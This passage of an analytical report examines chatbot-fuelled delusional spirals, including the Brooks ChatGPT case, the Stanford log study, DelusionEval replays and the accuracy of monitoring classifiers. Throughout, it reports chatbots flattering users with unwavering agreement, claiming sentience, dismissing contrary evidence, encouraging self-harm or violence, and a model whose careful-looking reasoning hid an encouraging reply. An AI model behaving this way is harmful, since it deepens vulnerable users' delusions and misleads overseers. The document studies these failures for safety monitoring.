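Brooks stayed sceptical and wrote to OpenAI's support team, offering full transcripts. After an automated exchange, he received the advice about personalisation settings. He replied that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the safety or legal team. Support then told him that ChatGPT can get things wrong and suggested that he click thumbs-down on bad answers. He sent more detail, with files of excerpts, and again nobody engaged with it. Adler sympathises with the support staff, who handle an enormous number of questions and are often not prepared for users in crisis. But OpenAI now had a written account of a delusional spiral from the person who had been through it, with evidence attached, and this was at least as clear a signal as a classifier was likely to produce.

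OpenAI's public position changed over the following months. In August it acknowledged that its model had been "too agreeable," as Psychiatric Times (2025) reported, and in October it published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis, mania or emotional attachment. By November, without using OpenAI's logs, New York Times reporters had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine had been hospitalized and three had died.

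### Would the classifiers have caught it?

Adler later ran some of Brooks's conversations through classifiers that OpenAI had published with the MIT study. The news report *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* gives the results for a sample of 200 messages. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness, for instance by agreeing that he was a genius.

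The small sample is not the main weakness of these figures. If Adler drew the 200 messages at random, the 85% figure is accurate to within about five percentage points. He also counted individual messages, so his result is not inflated by long conversations getting more flags.

Press accounts of Adler's analysis give no comparable figures for ordinary chats, which matter because GPT-4o's replies were flattering to users in general at the time. A score of 85% would barely distinguish Brooks from ordinary users if 80% of the replies they received also showed unwavering agreement, but he would have stood out within a few dozen messages if their figure were only 5%.

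Knowing the average score for ordinary users would not be enough either, because some harmless conversations score far above it. A poet who asks for encouragement, for example, might get only agreement and praise. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users that spring. If one in 1,000 of them had harmless conversations that scored as high as Brooks's, OpenAI would have had 500,000 such accounts to sort through.

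The participants in the MIT study's trial could serve as a baseline for fairly ordinary use. Most of the first 25 classifiers flagged little for most people, but they detect things like pet names and requests for comfort, and their published definitions include no item for unwavering agreement or uniqueness. Those two presumably belong to a second set of 53, which Phang and colleagues wrote later. They ran the second set only on the trial's 31,857 conversations, because it was larger and had no first stage to screen out irrelevant chats. The published results count conversations rather than messages, so a comparison would require scoring the trial chats and the other chats in the same way. The classifiers' instructions are public, so outside researchers could do this with any collection of chats whose users had agreed to share them.

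Phang and colleagues regard their first set of classifiers as a source of descriptive statistics, not a precise account of individual interactions. But the classifiers could have been useful to OpenAI even if they failed to single out Brooks. High scores across ordinary chats would have meant that the model was agreeing with nearly everyone, which is what the missing sycophancy test should have measured in April. OpenAI could have scored the new and old versions on the same prompts before launch and compared the results.

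OpenAI has not said whether it was running any of these classifiers on live chats in May. It had called the MIT collaboration a first step and had not committed to using the tools. Adler's complaint to Nolan about a disconnected signal would fit either case. OpenAI needed to start running the classifiers or, if it already was, to have someone receive the results. The Times reported that the company was not searching for distress, which makes it more likely that the classifiers were not running. But OpenAI could still have been running one that measures ChatGPT's agreement, since that is not a search for distressed users.

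OpenAI could most plausibly have found Brooks by combining the classifiers with the number of hours he spent chatting. The company had already ranked accounts by daily voice messages for the MIT study. A similar ranking of typed conversations would probably have put Brooks, who was chatting for more than ten hours a day, near the top, along with programmers, novelists and people running automated scripts. Running the agreement and uniqueness classifiers on that group alone would have cost little, and staff could then have read the chats from the few accounts that scored highest on every measure. By March, OpenAI had everything it needed to do this except a rule allowing staff to read those chats. Nobody has published a test of how many harmless accounts such a list would contain.

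## What the records of affected users contain

A developer can search for more people like Brooks only if their conversations have something in common. Moore and colleagues did the first in-depth study of such conversations. Their 19 participants supplied 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations.

### Nineteen people and 391,562 messages

Many of the participants came from a support group, and others had already appeared in press reports. People who still believe what a chatbot told them are unlikely to join such a study, and the study included nobody who had similar conversations without coming to harm. The researchers also had no medical records, so they relied on the logs and participants' own accounts.

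Two of the 19 participants supplied almost half of the messages, while five supplied a single conversation each, the shortest 125 messages long. To keep the heaviest users from dominating the results, the researchers calculated each rate separately for every participant and then averaged the rates. On average, 15.5% of a participant's messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages.

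Many of the beliefs would be easy to notice for anyone who read these logs. Nine participants developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light. One decided to tell space agencies about a method of seeing into the future. Another began by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. A third presented articles and friends' accounts as evidence that the chatbot was not sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

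Participants' relationships and careers suffered, and one participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, but explicit statements about suicide or violence were rare in the logs. The researchers confirmed 69 messages expressing suicidal thoughts and 82 expressing violent thoughts, together about one message in 2,600. Only three participants sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones. A monitor that searched only for such messages would have found little or nothing in most of the logs.

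The chatbot responded inconsistently to these messages. It discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56.4% of suicidal messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. It discouraged violence after 16.7% of violent messages and encouraged or facilitated it after 33.3%. One sentence in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, but the paper's chart and the project's website both give 33.3%. The 33.3% figure is uncertain because it is based on 82 messages and on a category in which human raters agreed with only three of the ten flags they checked.

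Some individual replies are less ambiguous. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to.

### Romance and long conversations

After a romantic message from either side, conversations went on for more than twice as long as after other messages. Moore and colleagues estimated this with a regression, a method that finds the equation that best fits a set of data. For each pattern, they fitted this equation:

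log(messages remaining) = a + b × (1 if the message shows the pattern, 0 if not) + c × (fraction of the conversation already over)

Raising e (about 2.718) to the power b gives the ratio of the number of messages remaining after a message that shows the pattern to the number remaining after one that doesn't, at the same relative point in a conversation. For romantic messages, the ratio was above 2.

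This result means that romantic messages tend to occur in longer conversations. It does not show that romance kept people talking, because the result would be the same if long conversations tended to become romantic. Comparing messages at the same relative point comes close to comparing the total lengths of their conversations. For example, a romantic message halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 messages after it, while an ordinary message halfway through a conversation of 500 has 250.

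Differences between people could produce the same result. A lonely person might both flirt more and talk longer than someone who uses the chatbot for spreadsheets. The researchers accounted for the similarity between one person's messages when calculating the margin of error, but they did not compare each person's romantic conversations with that person's other conversations. That comparison would remove the effect of lasting differences between people, though a bad week could still lead someone to flirt more and talk longer. A developer could settle the question by giving randomly chosen users a chatbot that declines romance and measuring how long they talk.

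A monitor can use the link between romance and conversation length without knowing its cause, since long romantic conversations are worth checking either way. The cause matters more for the researchers' recommendation that general-purpose chatbots should not express romantic or platonic interest in users. If long conversations simply tend to become romantic, this rule would change the chatbot's messages without shortening the conversations.

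The researchers also report that in the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express romantic interest itself, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. The 7.4 must be a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. Romantic messages from the chatbot make up about 11.5% of the whole collection, so three messages picked at random would include at least one about 31% of the time, and 7.4 times 31% is more than 100%. An odds ratio of 7.4 would raise the probability from 31% to about 77%, making a romantic message roughly two and a half times as likely.

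Some of that increase would appear even if the chatbot never responded to the user's flirting, because romantic messages cluster in certain conversations and the baseline also includes conversations about physics or business ideas.

### Replaying the conversations to newer models

Most of the replies in these logs came from GPT-4o, so the logs are limited evidence about newer models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by replaying parts of the conversations to them. The researchers split the transcripts of 18 users into stretches of up to 20 messages and looked for those in which the original chatbot often showed one of 16 behaviours. After checking the candidates by hand, they had 677 test histories, of which 589 were distinct because the same stretch could be used for several behaviours.

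For each user message, the tested model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, scored the reply using the definitions from the earlier study. The researchers then discarded the reply, so the conversation history contained only the original chatbot's replies. This measures how a model behaves when it takes over a conversation that has already gone wrong. It doesn't show whether the conversation would have gone wrong with the tested model from the start.

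The table gives results for several models available in spring 2026, including Grok from xAI and Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each column covers only the stretches of conversation chosen for that behaviour.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
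| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 5.7% |

When researchers replayed the conversations with GPT-4o, it endorsed delusions less than half as often as the original replies had, although it had written most of them. The researchers expected a drop because they had picked these stretches for the chatbot's bad behavior, and repeating something chosen for being extreme tends to give a milder result. The replay also left out the system prompt and any notes from past chats that ChatGPT had used. Newer models are therefore more fairly compared with the GPT-4o replay than with the original replies. The rate of endorsing delusions was 36.7% in the GPT-4o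 replay and 1.2% with GPT-5.4.

Some older and smaller models did better than newer or larger ones. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, endorsed delusions in only 18.5% of replies. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest about three times as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen3.5-9B, also small, rarely endorsed delusions but hardly ever discouraged self-harm, so a low delusion score doesn't show that a model is safe.

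GPT-5.4 also did worse in longer conversations. When the researchers put 350 earlier messages in front of the test history, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Some of this increase could come from the model copying bad replies in the longer history, so Moore and colleagues adjusted for how often the original chatbot had already shown the behaviour. Each extra 100 messages still added about four percentage points to the rate of delusional behaviour and six to the rate of romantic or other relationship behaviour. A developer that tests its models only on short conversations will probably underestimate both.

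The 18 users contributed between 3 and 99 stretches of conversation each, but leaving out any one user did not reverse the main comparisons between models. A more serious limitation is that the researchers replayed no ordinary conversations, so the test can rank models on some of the worst conversations available but cannot show how often a model reinforces a delusion in normal use.

### What a diagnosis adds

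A clinician can ask how long someone has held a belief, whether they are sleeping, what drugs they have taken and what their family has noticed. In the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and worsening mental state, but not the primary cause of the psychosis. A developer who read only the messages could easily have blamed the chatbot alone.

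Medical history can also show whether an episode is someone's first. A first episode in a person who had been well is better evidence that something new contributed than a relapse in someone who has been ill for years. It is still weak evidence that the chatbot contributed, because every psychotic illness has a first episode, and many people are now using a chatbot when theirs begins.

Clinicians, unlike developers, may not have access to a patient's chatbot conversations. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, some patients tell clinicians that they use a chatbot but not what they have shared with it. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) found 38 patients with potentially harmful chatbot use in the records of a large psychiatric service, but their search could find only what clinicians had written down. The case report recommends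 asking patients which models they use, how often, for what purpose and with what effect on their work and relationships.

*The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the published clinical reports can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions, but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, finds that dependence on chatbots and withdrawal symptoms are associated with mental health symptoms. This association may arise because people who are already unwell turn to chatbots more.

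Users disclose some of their medical history in chatbot conversations. In the Stanford collection, 15 of the 19 participants sent at least five messages that the classifier marked as mentioning their own mental health condition, and 16 sent at least five about feeling isolated. A monitor could gather such remarks across an account, but they would be of limited use because the category includes self-diagnosis and conditions such as ADHD, which are weak indicators of a person's risk of psychosis.

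Interviews can fill in some of what people did and thought outside their chats. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. The interviews include experiences that nobody typed into a chatbot, but they depend on memory, and the interviewees already believed they had been through a spiral. Timestamped logs could show where a person's account gets the order of events wrong.

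### Devotion outside the chat

Some participants in the Stanford study wrote openly about their devotion. One told the chatbot that they would stop paying the company that kept it "enslaved". Others used coded messages to check that the same being had returned in a new session. In one of the DelusionEval histories, a user wants to travel the world telling the story of the chatbot's "inception" and encouraging people to let their own AI choose a name. The log doesn't show whether the user made the trip.

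The larger Qwen model's reply to that user shows that a model can mistake devotion for fiction. In the reasoning it wrote before answering, the model described the exchange as role-play and concluded that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense". It then told the user that this was "the mission I was born for". A developer who read only the reasoning might think the model had handled the conversation carefully and miss that its reply encouraged the user to go.

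In 2025 Adele Lopez described what she called "parasitic AI" after recording public accounts devoted to chatbot personas, characters that a chatbot adopts and that some users come to treat as real beings. The loose online movement around these personas became known as Spiralism. The word "parasitic" suggests that a persona spreads at its user's expense. Public posts are weak evidence of this because they don't show whether the chatbot asked the user to publish them or the user asked the chatbot for something to post. The private logs could show which happened, but only the users and the developer have them.

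TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* cites a report in The Verge that posts associated with the Spiralism movement dropped sharply after OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. The drop suggests that GPT-4o contributed to the personas, since withdrawing one model should have made less difference if they had come entirely from users' imaginations. However, some followers may have moved to private groups or lost interest for other reasons.

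Lopez also said that about half of the accounts she had recorded were still active and devoted to the subject, so withdrawing the model evidently did not end their owners' interest. It is hard to say whether half is a lot, since many hobby accounts go quiet within a year. She added that newer models could still produce similar behaviour under some conditions.

TechRepublic also describes an experiment by Anthropic on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Emotional disclosures and philosophical discussions about a model's identity moved the models away from their usual assistant persona, while conversations about coding and writing moved them much less. This supports Lopez's claim that certain conversations bring out a different character, but it does not show that the character tries to recruit anyone.

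A developer's logs would show some of this activity. If followers copied a persona's instructions from public posts, the same passage would appear in many unrelated accounts, and software could find it without judging anyone's state of mind. The software would also find song lyrics, prayers and popular tips for writing prompts, so someone would have to read the matches. The developer would not see what followers wrote to each other elsewhere, or what they did after moving to another company's chatbot.

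### Signs that recur, and where else they occur

Several signs recur in almost every log in the Stanford collection. The table counts the participants whose logs contain at least five messages with each sign, because a single flag among thousands of messages may be a mistake. The last column lists harmless settings in which a monitor might find the same sign.

| Sign | Participants, out of 19 | Harmless settings |
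|---|---|---|
| Chatbot attaches grand importance to the user or their ideas | 19 | Fantasy role-play |
| Chatbot uses metaphysical themes | 19 | Religion, astrology, fiction |
| User treats the chatbot as a person | 19 | Role-play, affection |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 18 | Science fiction, companion apps |
| User expresses a delusional belief | 18 | Fiction mistaken for belief |
| Chatbot claims a unique bond with the user | 17 | Romantic role-play |
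| Chatbot dismisses contrary evidence | 16 | Debate practice |
| User expresses romantic interest | 15 | Romantic role-play, affection |

Praise is even more common but is a weaker sign of harm. The researchers classified more than 70% of chatbot messages as sycophantic. The project's website lists restating the user's words as the most common form, at 36.3%, but the paper's table puts praise and encouragement at 65%. That category includes ordinary kindness. In one of the DelusionEval histories, the model congratulates a user on 30 days of sobriety, and the reply received the maximum score for affirmation, though a monitor would be wrong to treat it as a warning sign.

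The researchers' definition of a delusion excludes widely held beliefs, including astrology and the common religions, but their definition of metaphysical themes includes astrology, telepathy and souls. An astrologer who uses a chatbot to draft horoscopes would therefore repeatedly trigger the classifier for metaphysical themes without being deluded. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes other users who report "spiritual awakening" experiences. These do not count as mental illness but can still be profoundly destabilising, so a developer cannot simply ignore every conversation that sounds religious.

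Fiction is even harder to separate from belief. At least three participants reached their beliefs through stories. One discussed science fiction, one wrote a screenplay and one wrote tales about cosmology. A monitor that skipped fiction would have missed how all three cases began. The researchers' category for romantic interest deliberately includes role-play between user and chatbot, so it also includes users who are only role-playing.

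The chatbot's reply can help tell the two apart. In a replayed conversation, a user wrote a lyrical love scene addressed to the chatbot. GPT-5.4 Mini praised the writing, offered to continue or polish it, and scored 0 for romantic interest. The full GPT-5.4 answered as the lover and scored 10. But an adult who wants romantic fiction may well prefer the full model's reply, so a high score shows only that the model stayed in character.

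Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) gives three hallmarks of a spiral from Jared Moore, who led the study: the chatbot encourages grandiose ideas, the chatbot uses affectionate language, and the user wrongly believes it is sentient. The log of a harmless role-played romance with an android prince could appear to show all three. The user's actual belief would distinguish the two cases, but it is the hallmark that is hardest to infer reliably from text.

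Some of the recurring language may also be more characteristic of GPT-4o than of delusion. After reading logs that came mostly from GPT-4o, the researchers wrote a definition of metaphysical themes that lists words such as "recursion", "spiral", "resonance" and "lattice". Another model might encourage the same beliefs in different words, and a monitor that relied on this vocabulary would then work less well.

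Signs that connect the conversation with the rest of the user's life are more telling. A novelist doesn't need to notify space agencies, and someone who enjoys role-play doesn't usually devise a greeting to check that the same being has come back. It is more unusual for a user to act on a belief that only the chatbot supports, while the chatbot explains away friends' objections. Acting on a belief is not enough by itself, since religious people also change their lives for what they believe. Apart from suicide and violence, the 28 definitions have no category for acting on a belief, so the Stanford counts cannot show how many of the 19 participants fit this description.

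## How accurate the classifiers are

A sign that appears in every harmful log is of little use to a developer whose classifier also finds it in harmless chats or overlooks it in harmful ones. The teams that studied the Stanford logs, Claude conversations and emotional use of ChatGPT all checked their classifiers in some way. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, tested whether language models could recognise 14 signs of emotional overreliance in chats that users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI had donated. Each team compared something different:

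| Study | What the classifier judged | What the researchers compared it with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | One message, for one of 28 patterns | The majority view of three raters from the research team | 77.9% agreement on 560 items |
| Sharma and colleagues | A whole conversation, on a four-level scale | Human ratings | Over 95% within one level |
| Phang and colleagues | Conversations and messages, for emotional cues | A small set of internal examples, and users' survey answers | Labels correlated with the survey answers |
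| Nguyen and colleagues | One user message, for one of 14 signs | The majority view of three to five coders | 12 of 14 signs met the researchers' standard |

Only the survey answers came from outside the conversations. The other comparisons show whether classifiers label a text the way human readers do, and those readers had no information about the user's life beyond the text.

### Agreement and chance

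For each of their 28 patterns, Moore and colleagues drew ten messages that the software had marked as showing the pattern and ten at random. Three members of the team rated each message without seeing the software's label. The label matched the majority rating in 436 of the 560 cases, or 77.9%.

Two raters who guess will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (a − c) ÷ (1 − c)

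The software and the raters agreed on 77.9% of items. The software marked 299 items yes, and the raters marked 191 yes. If both had assigned those labels at random, they would have agreed 48.9% of the time. Kappa, which adjusts for this chance agreement, is therefore (77.9% − 48.9%) ÷ (100% − 48.9%), or about 0.57 (0.566 in the paper). A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

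Agreement among the human raters was 0.613 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The software therefore agreed with the team almost as well as team members agreed with each other. This comparison probably makes the software look slightly better than it is, because it was compared with the team's majority vote, which cancels out individual slips and is easier to match than one person's answers.

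The correction matters in the random half of the sample, where agreement was 87.1% but kappa was only 0.448. The raters found the pattern in just 25 of those 280 messages, so a program that never flagged anything would have agreed with them 91.1% of the time but had a kappa of zero.

The way the team drew the sample also affects recall, which was 95.8% on all 560 items but 76% on the random half. The software had picked the other half, so most of the positives in the full sample were ones it had already found. The 76% is the fairer figure, but it is based on only 25 positives, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 89%.

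Agreement varied widely between patterns. Kappa was 0.898 for romantic interest from the chatbot and 0.886 for claims of sentience. Agreement was poor for chatbots that misrepresent their own abilities, for instance by promising something they can't do. The paper's text gives a kappa of 0.08 for this pattern, but its table gives 0.25, which matches the table's counts. The raters upheld only four of 13 flags for grand importance, which appeared in all 19 participants' logs, and they often disagreed with each other about it, with a kappa of 0.167.

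For chatbots that dismiss contrary evidence, the software and the majority agreed on all 20 items only because neither found any examples, so the result can't show whether the software would detect one. With 20 items per pattern, two or three changed labels could also reorder the whole list.

The researchers revised their definitions over three rounds, using messages from the participants' logs to find and fix disagreements. The final test used logs from the same 19 people, so a classifier tuned this way may do worse on other people's logs. The researchers suggest that future work test for this.

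The researchers confirmed by hand 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts, a precision of 85%, and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts, or 62%. Neither check measured recall, because nobody read all the messages that the software had not flagged. Reading messages at random would be a slow way to measure it, because confirmed suicidal messages were so rare that the researchers would have had to read nearly 300,000 messages to find 50.

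### Why "within one level" is lenient

More than 95% of Claude Opus 4.5's ratings fell within one level of the human rating on the scale that Sharma and colleagues used (none, mild, moderate and severe). With only four levels, this is a lenient test. If the human ratings were spread evenly, a program that picked levels at random would be within one level 62.5% of the time. A program that always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only on severe conversations, so it would also score above 95% on any test set in which fewer than 5% of conversations were severe.

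Ratings one level apart can describe very different conversations. For distortion of reality, "mild" includes a chatbot that lets a wrong statistic pass, "moderate" one that validates questionable beliefs, and "severe" one that confirms a delusion. This test would count a classifier as correct if it rated either the confirmed delusion or the uncorrected statistic as moderate. Many of the study's results combine moderate and severe conversations, so rating the uncorrected statistic as moderate would put a nearly harmless chat in the group that the researchers count as a problem. A monitor would learn more from how often the classifier puts a conversation on the right side of the line between mild and moderate.

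The first screen kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and any that Opus then missed reduced the share found further. If Opus recognised a hypothetical 80% of the relevant conversations it received, the two stages together would find about 72% of all relevant conversations.

Phang and colleagues checked OpenAI's emotional-use classifiers more informally, testing each one on "a small set of internal conversation examples". The match with users' survey answers adds some support, but a correlation across a few hundred people can exist even when many individual labels are wrong. The team also classified messages one at a time in the trial's chats, but whole conversations in a single query in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. Good results from one version wouldn't guarantee good results from the other.

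Their design also causes some misses. The detailed classifiers, such as the one for pet names, run only if a related broad classifier has found something like loneliness or dependence. Otherwise the software records the detail as absent without looking for it. This saves a lot of computing, but the classifiers might miss a chatbot calling a user "honey" throughout a chat about tax returns.

### Detecting overreliance

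Nguyen and colleagues gave their models up to five messages before the one being judged and up to five after it, which is more context than the Stanford team provided. The later messages help clarify ambiguous remarks, but a live monitor doesn't have them yet, so these results apply more directly to scans run afterward.

The researchers scored each detector with F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR ÷ (P + R) and is high only when both are high. They called a detector satisfactory if its F1 was at least 0.70 and the average of its F1 scores for presence and absence was at least 0.80. They chose these thresholds themselves because they knew of no established standard for the task.

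Twelve of the 14 signs had at least one satisfactory detector, but some of the highest scores are based on very few people. One detector perfectly recognised messages in which users said that the chatbot made them feel less alone, but there were only seven such messages, from four transcripts. Another scored 0.955 for distress about the chatbot's affection, using 27 messages from two transcripts. A detector could score this high by learning how two people write.

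The models detected none of the five messages in which users said they didn't need to talk to other people, and they missed the only message labelled as compulsive return. The first failure matters because withdrawal from others is a large part of dependence, but six messages are too few to show that the models can't detect these signs. Compulsive return might be easier to detect from timestamps than from what users write.

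For each sign, Nguyen and colleagues tried several models and prompting methods and reported the best combination. Choosing the best combination on the same messages used to measure its accuracy tends to overstate how well it will do on new ones. The test sets also had a much higher share of positive examples than real chats, with one for every four negatives. In the full transcripts, users treated the chatbot as a genuine companion in 457 of their 12,726 messages, or 3.6%. The researchers warn that their precision figures don't apply at such low rates.

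### What a low base rate does to precision

How far precision falls depends on three quantities: recall r, the base rate p, and the false-positive rate f, which is the share of unaffected people or messages that the classifier wrongly flags:

precision = rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p))

The numerator is the share of everyone examined who is correctly flagged, and the denominator is that share plus the share who is wrongly flagged.

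The best detector of users treating a chatbot as a genuine companion had an F1 of 0.70. Suppose its precision and recall were both 70%. On a set with 100 positives and 400 negatives, it would raise 70 correct flags and 30 wrong ones, a false positive rate of 30 ÷ 400, or 7.5%. At the real base rate of 3.6%, its precision would then be about 26%. The true figure may be higher, because half of the negatives in the test were messages with other signs of overreliance, which are harder to distinguish from positives than ordinary chat is.

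Psychosis and mania are much rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of either. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 560,000 people. The next table assumes a recall of 95% and three false-positive rates. These rates are illustrative and don't describe OpenAI's system.

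| False-positive rate | Affected users flagged | Unaffected users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 532,000 | 7,994,400 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 532,000 | 799,440 | 40% |
| 0.01% | 532,000 | 79,944 | 87% |

With a false-positive rate of 1%, about 15 of every 16 people the classifier flags in the top row are unaffected. Even if it found every affected person, precision would rise only from 6.2% to 6.5%, so nearly all of the improvement in precision has to come from fewer false flags.

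The same classifiers would also flag people in a population with no cases. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they would flag 800,000 of 800 million people, more than the 560,000 that OpenAI estimates are affected. A company that published its flag rate as an estimate of prevalence could therefore report hundreds of thousands of cases when there were none.

In a footnote, OpenAI compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It accepts some false positives to get useful recall. The post gives no figures for precision or recall. The false-positive rate can't be much above 0.07% if that figure is simply the share of users the system flags, but it could be higher if OpenAI corrected the figure for errors.

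A developer needs a large test to show that a classifier's false-positive rate is very low. If the classifier wrongly flags none of n unaffected people, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing that the rate is under 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 unaffected people with no false flags, and showing that it is under 0.01% takes about 30,000. The random half of the Stanford test contained 255 negatives.

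In the Stanford results, the rate of false flags also depends heavily on the pattern being detected. Across all 28 patterns, the classifier wrongly flagged 30 of those 255 negatives, or 11.8%. These messages came from people in delusional spirals, so ordinary chats would presumably contain fewer near misses. The classifier for suicidal thoughts raised only 12 false flags in the whole collection, which is fewer than one per 10,000 user messages even if users wrote just a third of the messages. A narrow definition and a high threshold can evidently keep false flags very rare. But to catch a delusional spiral early, a developer would need to detect patterns that are harder to define, such as grand importance.

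A classifier's false-positive rate is much higher per person than per message, because each person sends many messages. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 10,000 and a user sends 300 messages a week. If the errors are independent, the user has about a 3% chance of at least one false flag that week. A developer that wants to wrongly flag only one in 1,000 unaffected users a week must either make its message classifier far more accurate or require several flags before it acts.

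### How far experts agree

All of these calculations assume that each case has a correct answer. For its October 2025 update, OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to review more than 1,800 ChatGPT replies in serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Because they were judging replies, the figure doesn't show how often they would agree that a user was psychotic, which they would have to infer from text without an interview.

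Clinicians would also agree on some replies by chance, and how often depends on the share of replies that were undesirable. If half were, 71% to 77% agreement would correspond to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.42 to 0.54. If only a fifth were, two clinicians could agree 68% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.09 to 0.28.

Disagreement between experts limits the accuracy that any classifier can appear to have. Suppose that each reply does have a correct label and that each clinician gives it with probability q, making mistakes independently. Two clinicians then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

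agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 71% to 77% implies that each clinician is right about 82% to 87% of the time. A perfect classifier would therefore seem to be wrong 13% to 18% of the time if a researcher compared it with one clinician. The majority view of three such clinicians would be right about 92% to 95% of the time, which is a good reason to pay for three. It would not correct mistakes they all share, such as taking an unfamiliar religious belief for a delusion.

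The Stanford raters agreed more readily that a pattern was absent than that it was present. In the random half of their sample, all three marked 233 messages as negative. Of the 25 messages that a majority marked as positive, all three agreed on only 13. Nguyen and colleagues report somewhat better agreement, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 for signs of overreliance. Alpha is similar to kappa but allows the number of raters to vary. Their coders came from computer science and communication and had practised on shared transcripts, so they could have interpreted the instructions the same way and still misjudged the users.

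Even a perfectly accurate classifier might not identify the people a developer most wants to help. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of overreliance in 72 of their 114 transcripts, but visible harm linked to the chatbot in only 12. A perfect detector of overreliance would have flagged all 72, including at least 60 in which the coders saw no such harm. Some of those users may have been harmed offline, while others may simply have liked talking to their chatbot.

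### Role-play, euphemism, language and culture

Before testing any detectors, Nguyen and colleagues read their 155 transcripts and removed 41 that consisted only of role-played stories. This made sense for their study, because a character's despair may not be the user's, but it probably also removed much of what the detectors would have misclassified. A developer can't remove role-play by hand from millions of chats, so it would need another classifier, which would make its own errors.

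Even people reading carefully found it hard to tell fiction from genuine companionship or harm. In one message that the coders counted as treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, the user asked it for a story about its "life as a spy". One of the 12 users with visible harm spent the conversation acting out a fictional breakup with the chatbot, which played an ex-partner.

Developers who excluded everything that looks like fiction would also miss people who use it to talk about themselves. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of long role-plays about characters who were suicidal or abused. The software rated these users as moderately vulnerable. The users mostly kept authorial control of the story, but two briefly disclosed their own distress or explained that they were using the role-play to work through trauma.

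Some of these errors occur because the classifier reads too little of the conversation. The Stanford classifier sees only three earlier messages, so if a user set out the premise of a novel 200 messages ago, it would lack the context showing that a threat came from the novel's villain. Including more context would help, but it would also raise the cost of each judgement.

Euphemism causes the opposite error. The Stanford definition of suicidal thoughts covers only explicit statements about the present or future and excludes song lyrics and figures of speech such as "dying of laughter", which is probably one reason for its high precision. It would also miss a user who wrote that he would be "going home" soon and meant that he planned to kill himself.

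The human raters and the software both looked for explicit statements, so the validation wouldn't count it as a mistake if both missed something a user meant but didn't say outright. OpenAI includes implicit indicators when it counts messages about suicide, which should find more of these users but also leaves more to interpretation.

Moore and colleagues list several cases in which the private language of a spiral made messages hard for their software, their raters or both to label. In one, the chatbot told a user that he would one day use a "resurrection method" on a human body. The software and one of the three raters marked this as encouraging self-harm. The other two raters didn't, because it was unclear whose body was meant. In another, the chatbot begged a distressed user to put down a knife, and the software labeled this as discouraging violence against others, although the user seemed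 to be the one in danger. Sending either message to a person for review would still have been useful, even with the wrong label.

Most of this evidence comes from conversations in English. Phang and colleagues analysed only English conversations, Moore and colleagues excluded logs in other languages, and the donated companion chats came from English-speaking adults. The accuracy figures may not hold for users who write in Hindi or switch languages within a message.

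Because manners differ between cultures, a classifier that gave much weight to respectful titles would also flag people who were only being polite. Sharma and colleagues found titles such as "Sensei", "Shifu" and "Maestro" in conversations where users treated Claude as an authority. These can be ordinary, respectful ways to address a teacher in Japanese, Chinese, and Italian or Spanish. These users also asked Claude for permission or orders, so the titles weren't the only evidence.

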